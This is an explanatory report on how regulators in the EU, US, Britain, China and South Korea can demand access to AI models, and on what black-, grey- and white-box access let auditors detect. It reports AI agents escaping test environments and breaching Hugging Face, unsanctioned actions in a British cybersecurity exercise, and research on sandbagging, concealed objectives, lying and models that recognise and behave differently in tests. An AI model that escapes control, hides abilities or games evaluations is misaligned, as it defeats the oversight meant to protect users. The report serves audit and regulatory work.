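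The breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents led to more pointed questions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a press account that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Accounts of the timing differ, possibly because there were two rounds of questions. Bloomberg places the questions about the breaches in October, while Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that specific questions about the incidents had gone to the two companies on Friday, November 6, after they had answered a more general request.

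Virkkunen's explanation for questioning OpenAI and Anthropic again, reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), is a good argument for having this power. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. So it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. Reports on single events would not necessarily have answered these questions.

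The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by December 6. It was still assessing both companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), and people familiar with the plans said a decision could come in December or slip to January. Opening formal proceedings would be the first step toward a fine, but it would not give the Commission any new access, because the implementing regulation lets it use its investigative powers before proceedings open.

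The Commission is unlikely to impose a penalty quickly, judging by its record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Christoph notes that it opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect and soon pursued other platforms, but none of these early cases produced a fine in the first year. The Commission also faces political pressure to go slowly. Bloomberg notes that the probes could worsen relations with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

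### Whether the law covers models under test

The agents escaped during tests, and the AI Act exempts some testing. Article 2(8), in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", but it doesn't exempt testing "in real world conditions".

A company could argue that this settles the matter, because it was testing a model that nobody could buy, in an environment it had meant to keep closed. According to the Act's explanatory text, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the exclusion also covers product-oriented research and testing, so the commercial purpose makes no difference. The Act defines testing in "real world conditions" as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accident does not fit easily under that definition,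 since nobody intended to test these models on Hugging Face.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official with the opposing view. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission also told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, argued in the same article that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the real world.

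The exemption's wording favors the companies where a model has only ever run in tests. It contains no rule that a model enters the market by escaping, and a court might hesitate to add one. The Commission's case is much better for any model that the company had already released or put to ordinary work internally, since the testing was no longer "prior to" that release or use. The Commission could also avoid the question by asking about duties that apply regardless of the exemption, such as the duty of a company with models on the European market to assess their risks. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a theory of this kind, that the incidents amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

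Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover the breaches. Leaving this unclear especially hinders the correction of faults, because a developer with a fault in an unreleased model could challenge a demand for access in court. By the time the developer lost, the model might have been running inside the company for a year.

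### Access by consent

Government testers in the United States and Britain have no legal power to demand access to a model, but they have often seen more than regulators who expected to have that power. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access to selected partners. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public body to have tested the model directly, while European authorities had very little insight into it.

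Voluntary access can also produce findings unwelcome to the companies. The British institute put agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a fictional cybersecurity exercise 122 times. According to a news report carried by Euronext, it found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, and Anthropic's agent took 17 of them. The institute published these results even though it depends on both companies for future access.

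But when access depends on consent, the developer decides when to grant it. In May, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. In response, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Thirty members of the Parliament also wrote to Virkkunen asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access.

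Anthropic agreed in principle in June, and ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after the original announcement. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether political pressure or its new powers persuaded Anthropic. Neither side has disclosed which configuration of Mythos the agency received. This is a serious gap because the results of testing a model with one set of safeguards may not apply to the same model with another.

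The American arrangements are even harder to judge from outside. The White House's unpublished testing framework of August 2026 and its accord of September 29 both depend on developers' consent. Without published terms, outsiders cannot tell which models a developer has agreed to submit, at what stage or with which safeguards removed, so they cannot tell when it has broken the agreement.

Consent has advantages. A willing developer can lend engineers who explain an odd result in an afternoon, whereas one answering a legal demand will probably send everything through its lawyers. Testers can also start before anyone has proved that a law applies, a considerable benefit while Europe argues about its research exemption. Consent may well work better than compulsion for routine testing before release. It works worst when a regulator suspects a particular fault and the company doesn't want it confirmed.

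### Two bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make testing compulsory in the United States for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part in a new Department of Energy testing program and, on request, supply code, training data, weights and details of the model's architecture and training. A company that deployed such a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

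Unlike Europe's single large fine, a daily penalty keeps adding pressure as a company delays, with each week costing another $7 million or more. That is still a small sum for the largest developers, who would probably worry more about the ban on deploying the model.

The FRONTIER Act would instead use registration, audits and licensed verifiers who could see a developer's unredacted records. Officials would know from the registrations which companies to ask, which they would not under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. California, for example, lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they publish. With the unredacted records, a verifier could check whether the redactions cover trade secrets or failed tests.

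Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### China and South Korea

Article 19 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, lets government departments inspect these services and requires providers to cooperate. On request, a provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, the rules used to label it, and how its algorithms work. It must also give inspectors "necessary" technical and data support. The text does not list model weights or hosting infrastructure, but "necessary" support is broad enough that an official could ask for either.

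Penalties come mainly from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, the departments can warn a provider, order it to correct the problem and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. The Measures have an exemption similar to Europe's but clearer. They don't apply to companies or research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Measures wouldn't cover an accident like the Hugging Face breach, though other Chinese laws might.

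South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Article 40 lets the Ministry of Science and ICT demand materials from an AI business, or send officials into its offices to examine books, documents and other items. The ministry can do this only if it suspects a breach of certain duties, or receives a report or complaint about one. These duties include those on transparency and on the safety of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A complaint from a member of the public can therefore be enough to allow an inspection, which is largely not the case under the European and American rules in the previous section.

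The sanctions are weak, however. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and it applies to a company that defies an order to stop or correct a breach. The Act sets no fine for refusing the inspection. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

### Who may demand what

| Who | What they may demand | From whom | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
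| European Commission, for models | Documents, answers and access to the model, including weights and hosting infrastructure | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Up to 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Office, for products | Documents and answers, inspections of premises, interviews | Companies that build a product on their own model | Fines under the AI Act, depending on the type of request |
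| US and British testing institutes | Nothing; they agree on access with each developer | Developers that consent | None |
| Chinese government departments | Explanations of training data, labeling and algorithms; technical support | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Warnings, correction orders, suspension; penalties under other laws |
| South Korea's science ministry | Materials and on-site inspection | AI businesses suspected or accused of certain breaches | Up to 30 million won, for defying a correction order |
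| US Department of Energy, under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Code, data, weights, participation in testing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | At least $1 million a day if the model is deployed; not law |
| Licensed verifiers, under the FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records | Frontier developers | Not law |

Even the strongest row in the table is open to dispute. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and can at most impose fines. The Commission, however, lists restricting, withdrawing and recalling models among its powers, and Christoph reads Article 93 of the Act the same way. Scannell also argued, more convincingly, that a ban might achieve little if people can still reach the model over the internet.

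### Whether regulators have the staff

Published figures leave the size of Europe's enforcement team unclear. In spring 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July the Commission announced 38 additional people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil (2026), *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The Next Web reports that enforcement began with a team of 36. The total is just under 80 if the 38 were added to the 40, or about 40 if the figures describe roughly the same people.

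Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Even on the generous count, the office has about half of what the group thinks it will need. Since the Act passed, the office has also taken on supervision of both the products that developers build on their own models and the AI systems inside the largest online platforms.

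A team of 40 can probably manage the written requests. About ten companies received the safety questions, so the team has about four people for each if it does no other work. Evaluating a model takes far more work. Evaluators have to design tests that the developer hasn't seen, run them thousands of times, work out whether an odd result comes from the model or the test, and defend their conclusion against a company that has more engineers and knows its own system better. Virkkunen said that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work needs great expertise and enough time.

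Hiring outside experts helps only up to a point. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff, and independence rules shrink it further. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would draw on much the same people. A regulator would also need enough experts of its own to notice an outside assessor's mistakes.

The office could manage one serious evaluation at a time, perhaps two, if it chose its cases carefully. Evaluating two developers whose agents broke into other companies in the same summer would use all of that capacity, so the office would have to delay evaluating the epilepsy chatbot.

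## Choosing how much access to the model is needed

An office that can manage only one serious evaluation at a time has good reason to ask for no more access than the evaluation needs. Deeper access requires scarcer specialists, takes longer to arrange and increases the risk of leaks. Too little access is also dangerous, because a test that cannot detect a fault will produce a clean result even if the fault is there.

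### What an examiner can do at each level

With black-box access, an examiner sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. This is enough to measure what a chatbot tells people, compare two versions and test ways around the safeguards. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model accepts so many possible inputs that examiners have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. The paper adds that they can't study the parts of a system separately. If the invented chatbot stopped giving out schedules for quitting epilepsy medicine, an examiner might not know whether the model had changed or a filter was blocking its replies.

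Black-box access can cover more than the public product. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes queries to versions saved during training, to a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and to a version with its filters switched off. The paper also classes the model's reasoning text as black-box, although it fits better under grey-box access because it shows part of how the model reached its answer.

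Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal information. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a health chatbot labels each case "urgent" or "routine". If it gives "routine" a probability of 1 in 10,000 for someone having a stroke, an examiner who can see the probabilities learns this from a single run, while one who sees only the answers would have to repeat the question tens of thousands of times. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning as grey-box access. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the examiner chooses, and it can bring out abilities that the model does not show when simply asked.

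With white-box access, an examiner can see the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while processing an input) and the gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. The examiner can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that cause a failure. The examiner can also alter the activations and see how the model's behavior changes, a technique called steering. The developer can allow all this without handing over a copy of the model, through what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which examiners run any analysis they like but cannot copy the weights. Even full white-box access doesn't reveal what the company knew or what data it used, so examiners have to learn that from its records.

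In 2024 researchers were still debating whether queries alone could support an audit. Casper and colleagues noted that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of proprietary models had relied on black-box access and limited documents. They also noted that Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defended black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves. The two papers are compatible, since a necessary minimum can still be insufficient. Later experiments suggest that queries are enough to answer some questions, but that even white-box tools often fail on others.

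### Three access levels and the EU Code

Under the EU Code of Practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and the Code lists three standards that could meet this requirement. Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each standard, covering information and time as well as the model itself.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
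| Access to the model | Black-box queries, including to training versions and helpful-only versions; reasoning text; filters on or off | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Also all activations and gradients, more flexible fine-tuning, and direct access to the filters |
| Information | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
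| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |
| Matching standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" processes |

Charnock and colleagues thought frontier companies could clearly provide Level 2 access. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Companies were also giving evaluators too little time. Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had each received less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

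Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the Code based on their interpretation of it, and they may have underestimated the access it requires. Under the Code's opening principles, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That would make Level 2 the usual starting point. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the Code's examples of adequate access, which include activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues reserve full access to both for Level 3, but an evaluator who needs them could cite the Code. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they could study only arrangements that companies had made public.

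The levels also depend on how big and risky a release is, which suits routine testing better than investigating a suspected fault. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users might well have counted as minor and qualified for Level 1. Level 1 would have been enough to investigate it, since the fault was plain in the model's replies. Finding a hidden objective in an equally minor update would probably require much more access. An investigator should therefore choose the level of access by starting from the question they need to answer.

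| Question | Access to start with | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the system fail in ordinary use? | Queries to the public version | Very rare failures, and situations nobody thought to test |
| Does it treat groups differently? | Many queries about comparable people | Biased reasoning behind equal-looking results |
| What could it do without safeguards? | Queries to the version with the fewest safeguards, then fine-tuning | Abilities that the model conceals |
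| Is it deceiving people? | Replies already known to be honest or false, plus activations from one layer | Kinds of lies that the detector has never met |
| Does it have a hidden objective? | Queries with full control of the input format, then activations and training data | Objectives that the developer has trained it not to reveal |
| Does it behave differently in tests? | Reasoning text, then activations | Test awareness that leaves no trace in either |

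### Failure rates in ordinary use

Queries can show how often the chatbot endorses a dangerous medical plan, but low rates take a surprising number of them. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the examiner finds the value of p that would make a clean run only 5% likely:

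(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 300 clean tests, an examiner can therefore be 95% confident only that the chatbot fails less than once in 100 tests. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. If the chatbot fails one of those 30,000, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, or roughly 1 in 6,300.

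Reuters reports that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. If each asked one question, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 4,000 bad answers a day. Software can easily send 30,000 questions, but doctors can't read that many replies, so another model would probably have to score them. If that model missed half of the bad replies, the upper bound on the failure rate would double to 1 in 5,000.

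The calculation also holds only if the test questions are a random sample of what people really ask. Suppose that 1 in 100 real conversations about medicine are long ones in which the user has already explained why she distrusts her doctor, and that the chatbot fails in 5% of these and never otherwise. Its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000. If the examiners send only short, single questions, they could run a million tests without seeing a failure, and the formula would give an upper bound of 3 in a million. Similarly, sending the same 300 questions 100 times each produces 30,000 results but little information about how the chatbot would answer any other question.

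More access doesn't remove this difficulty. Gradients can help an examiner find an input that makes the chatbot fail, which proves the failure is possible. To estimate how often it happens, the examiner still needs to know what users ask, and the best evidence is a sample of real conversations from the company's logs.

### Discrimination, swapped answers and lies

Goyal and colleagues measured how well extra queries or computing power can make up for shallow access. For each of three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it had, and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

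| | Discrimination | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| The probe's task | Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Decide whether a reported answer really belongs to the query | Decide whether a reply is a lie |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | The same | Reply text, a summary of word probabilities, then activations at six depths |
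| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 conversations with each model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

To estimate discrimination, the probes needed data and computing power much more than access. Among the larger probes, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap itself can run from 0 to 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can already see. A company that refuses to show a model's internals could therefore offer more queries instead, and this kind of audit would lose little. (Casper and colleagues caution that a system can pass simple statistical tests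 for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.)

The second task simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes responded to the auditor's query with the model's answer to a different input. The developer chose a similar input on which the model was about equally confident but gave the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the chance that they would rank a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

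Probes given only the model's predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or parameters they had. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the model's raw score raised the probes' score by 0.08, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Beyond about 100 queries per model, further queries made little difference. An auditor who suspects a developer of swapping answers therefore needs to see inside the model. Even with that access, the probes' average score reached only about 0.7.

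For the lie-detection task, the researchers used conversations in which the four language models judged simple factual statements, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The largest probes, given only the replies, scored 0.70 on average after training on 100 conversations and 0.86 after 3,000. Adding word probabilities raised the second figure to 0.90. Also adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised the scores to 0.92 after just 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger raised the average score across the four models by at most 0.035.

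Whether more data could make up for less access in this task depended on the model. For Mistral, 3,000 conversations without access to any hidden layers gave a slightly better score than 100 conversations with access to one layer (0.88 against 0.85). For Qwen, the larger set without access scored clearly worse (0.88 against 0.98). An auditor would not know in advance which pattern an unfamiliar model would follow.

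The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on one set of conversations, in which a user stated a harmful purpose and the model lied by picking the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Training on more conversations made detectors that used hidden layers slightly worse on new kinds of lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, probably because they had learned features specific to the lies in their training data. A regulator should therefore not accept a lie detector's finding that a model did not lie unless someone has tested the detector on the kind of lie in question.

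These experiments are a simplified version of an audit. The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five numbers, and frontier models may behave differently. The probes learned from cases with known answers, whereas a regulator will seldom have thousands of replies reliably labeled as lies. Human auditors, unlike the probes, can also follow up on an odd reply. Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, since better methods may exist. Any particular number is less likely to hold than the broad pattern that outputs suffice for measuring discrimination while internals matter for catching swapped answers.

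### Abilities and objectives that a model conceals

To find out what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, examiners need a version without them. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model refused to answer or did not know how. They can learn much of this by querying a helpful-only version with the filters off, and fine-tuning can reveal abilities that queries miss.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this in five models, some of which their colleagues had trained to hide abilities. When the auditors could question the models and examine their activations, they classified only one correctly. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Training reliably brought out the hidden abilities, but it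 also improved some models that had not been trained to hide any, so improvement did not prove concealment. This ambiguity matters less to a regulator who wants to know what a model can do than to one trying to prove concealment.

Hidden objectives are harder still, since the examiner doesn't know what to look for. In a 2025 auditing game, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated without knowing the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not.

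The game is good evidence that queries can be insufficient, but it involved only one model and a handful of teams. It also can't show how much the weights helped, because the successful team also had the training data. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats searching the training data, questioning the model and inspecting its internals as separate ways to find hidden objectives.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison without giving the investigator any training data. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or agreeing with users who are wrong. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and submitted ten guesses. With an ordinary chat interface, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box,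 raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text.

White-box tools helped less, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models where they did best. A tool that steered models toward honesty reduced the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the models often admitted to faults they did not have. On the hardest models, which had learned their behavior from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

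These results support black-box testing, but the best tools need control over the exact format of the input, including the ability to write the beginning of the model's reply or to do without the chat format. A public chatbot doesn't normally allow this, so a regulator that asks only for "black-box access" might not get this control. The agent's own limits also affected the results, because it often used good tools badly or misread their output. A more capable investigator might get more out of the white-box tools.

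One of the planted behaviors, agreeing with users who are wrong, closely resembles the fault in the epilepsy case. The agent identified it in 41 of 64 runs when it could read transcripts from Petri, a program that holds long, varied conversations with a model, compared with 17 using ordinary chat. For that kind of fault, better conversations would probably help a regulator more than access to the weights.

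### Models that recognize a test

All of this testing assumes that a model treats a test like any other conversation. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models can distinguish tests from real use substantially better than chance, and that this makes them behave differently in the two settings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

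*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) groups the ways of measuring evaluation awareness, which require different levels of access. Examiners who can only query the model can ask it whether it is being tested. If they have its reasoning text, they can use another model to search it for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". With white-box access, they can also look in the activations for signs that the model recognizes a test.

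In their own reports, developers usually check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested by reading its reasoning text, but this can miss a lot. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that mentions of being tested were extremely rare in its own tests, and treated the count as a lower bound because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing this awareness, after which the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. An examiner with white-box access could repeat a test with the same kind of steering to see whether a good result holds up. Steering is an imperfect check, however, because its effects differ in size and even direction from one model to another.

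Test awareness can invalidate the sample-size calculation. Suppose that a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 10% provide evidence about its ordinary behavior, so 30,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 3,000, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognizes every test, no number of clean results is enough. Examiners can't simply correct for this, because they don't know what share of tests the model recognizes.

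Regulators can make a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested by building tests from real conversations. They can also compare the failure rate in their tests with the rate in a sample of ordinary use. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the tests, and regulators could find it without access to the model's internals.

### Making the request

A regulator can use the following procedure to request the least access that will answer its question.

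1. **State the question precisely.** Define what counts as a failure, among which users, and how high a rate would justify action.
2. **Name the versions.** For a fault in public use, these are the versions before and after the update. For dangerous capabilities, it is the version with the fewest safeguards.
3. **Calculate the number of queries.** Divide 3 by the highest failure rate that would be acceptable, then ask for a connection and a period long enough to run that many tests.
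4. **List the ways a clean result could be wrong.** For each one, request the smallest thing that would expose it. This might be output probabilities for rare short answers, control of the input format for hidden behavior, or activations if the developer might be swapping answers.
5. **Try the method on known faults.** Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models for this kind of use. A method that misses most planted faults cannot clear a real model.
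6. **Say in advance what would justify deeper access.** If a second request could take months, include the deeper access in the original demand and use it only if the earlier tests make it necessary.
7. **Report the access along with the result.** As Casper and colleagues argue, readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what the auditors could see.

For the epilepsy chatbot, the regulator could at first request only query access to the old and new versions, with the same settings the public uses and enough capacity for 30,000 realistic conversations on each. If patients kept reporting dangerous advice that the tests failed to reproduce, the regulator would have reason to ask for reasoning text and activations too.

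## Obtaining and checking internal records

Tests can show that the new version of the epilepsy chatbot endorses dangerous plans and the old version doesn't. But investigators need the company's records to learn which change caused the fault, who knew about it before release, and why the company released the update anyway. They also need a way to tell whether they have received all the records.

### What each record can prove

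| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Which weights, instructions and filters were live on a given date | Why anyone changed them |
| Training and fine-tuning records | Which data and reward signals changed between versions | Whether a particular change caused the fault |
| Test results, including unpublished ones | What staff could have known before release | Behavior that nobody tested |
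| Safety case (a written argument that a release is safe enough) | Which evidence and assumptions the company relied on | Evidence that its writers left out |
| Release approval | Who decided, when and on what conditions | Whether anyone met the conditions |
| Monitoring logs | What users asked and what the system replied | Anything the company did not log or has deleted |
| User complaints | When the company first heard of a harm | How common the harm is, since most people never complain |
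| Incident files | What staff found and did once they recognized a problem | Problems that staff never classed as incidents |
| Staff messages | Doubts and pressures that never reached a formal document | Whether an offhand remark was a considered view |

Formal documents mostly describe what a company intended to do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in a huge data breach in 2017. An investigator who read only the policies would have found little wrong.

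Comparing records is usually more productive than reading them one at a time. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking that the company deployed the same weights that staff tested, and looking for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern in the minutes. They would also look for a case in which the company's safety framework stopped or changed a release. If there has never been one, the framework may have little practical effect.

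### Tying a reply to a system version

Suppose that the family of the woman in the invented case has a screenshot of the schedule the chatbot gave her. It shows the product's name and the time. To work out what produced the reply, an investigator has to:

1. find the request in the company's logs;
2. identify the weights that answered it, since a company may run several versions at once for different users;
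3. recover the instructions, filters and settings in force at that moment;
4. recover whatever else the model had in front of it, such as earlier messages, stored memories about the user or web pages it had looked up;
5. run the same input through the same setup many times and count how often the bad reply comes back.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a sample report form that asks for the AI model's version and its "deployment configuration". The family could not fill in either field, and only the developer could, if it had kept the right logs.

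Suppose also that the company had instructed the model to be more encouraging with half its users, and that the log doesn't record whether she was one of them. Investigators rerun her message and get the bad reply 1% of the time without the instruction and 3% of the time with it. The odds are then three to one that she was in the half with the instruction. Even in that half, a third of the bad replies would have occurred without it.

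A regulator could still act on those rates, because they show that removing the instruction would help most users. A court deciding the family's claim would find it harder to rely on them. If the company had deleted the old weights, nobody could rerun the model, and neither the regulator nor the court could establish the cause. Too few reruns can also mislead. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 reruns would miss the fault 37% of the time.

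Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose closing this gap with "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a reply and the exact model, configuration and retrieved material used to produce it. For instance, a developer could attach a signed code to every reply. A user could save the code with the conversation, and an investigator could later match it to the company's records. The EU's AI Act does not yet define such a mechanism.

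### What different investigators can recover

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into collecting evidence, preserving it, analyzing it and reporting the result. What an investigator can do at each stage depends on access. They use the three familiar terms for access to describe which records an investigator holds, a little differently from how most researchers on model testing use them. In their hypothetical example, a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product.

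| Access | Usual investigator | What it can recover | Conclusion in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's developer | Weights, training data and training settings | High confidence that poisoned fine-tuning examples caused the steering |
| Grey-box | The firm using the model | Logs, instructions, retrieved documents and records of the assistant's actions | Medium confidence; a suspect document did not reproduce the behavior alone, and the firm's policy checks had run as configured |
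| Black-box | An outside regulator | Inputs, replies, times and the version name it is given | Low confidence; the pattern is real, but the cause could lie in the model or in its inputs |

The regulator in the example also learns that the developer has updated the model, so it can't examine the system that did the harm. It has to study a surrogate, a model that imitates the original.

These confidence levels are illustrative. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a scaffold not yet validated on a body of real investigations, and they warn that methods for tracing behavior to training data are often approximate in large models. The developer also has the most to lose from an honest answer. A regulator should therefore treat the developer's explanation as a hypothesis and use its legal powers to get the records behind it. It should also consider whether the system did harm while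 working as built, without being attacked, which the paper lists as a possible cause. This is the most likely explanation in the case of the epilepsy chatbot.

The order in which investigators collect evidence matters because some of it disappears quickly. The paper ranks nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The working memory of the chips running the model is first, since the next request may overwrite it. The full text given to the model is second, and it usually disappears when the request ends unless someone logged it. Logs and databases last longer but change or expire. Weights and training data are the most stable.

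Stable evidence, such as model weights, is often the best for explaining a fault, but the developer usually keeps it, so a regulator can request it later. Logs may be deleted while the regulator spends its first month negotiating over weights, so its first letter should ask the company to save the logs, instructions and settings.

### Six records from an invented release

The following records are invented. They concern the update to the epilepsy chatbot, which the company released on March 16.

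| Date and record | Contents | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, training log | An engineer adds a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up clicks | A possible cause |
| March 9, unpublished test | On 400 dangerous medical plans, the old version endorses 4 and the new one 22 | Someone measured the fault before release |
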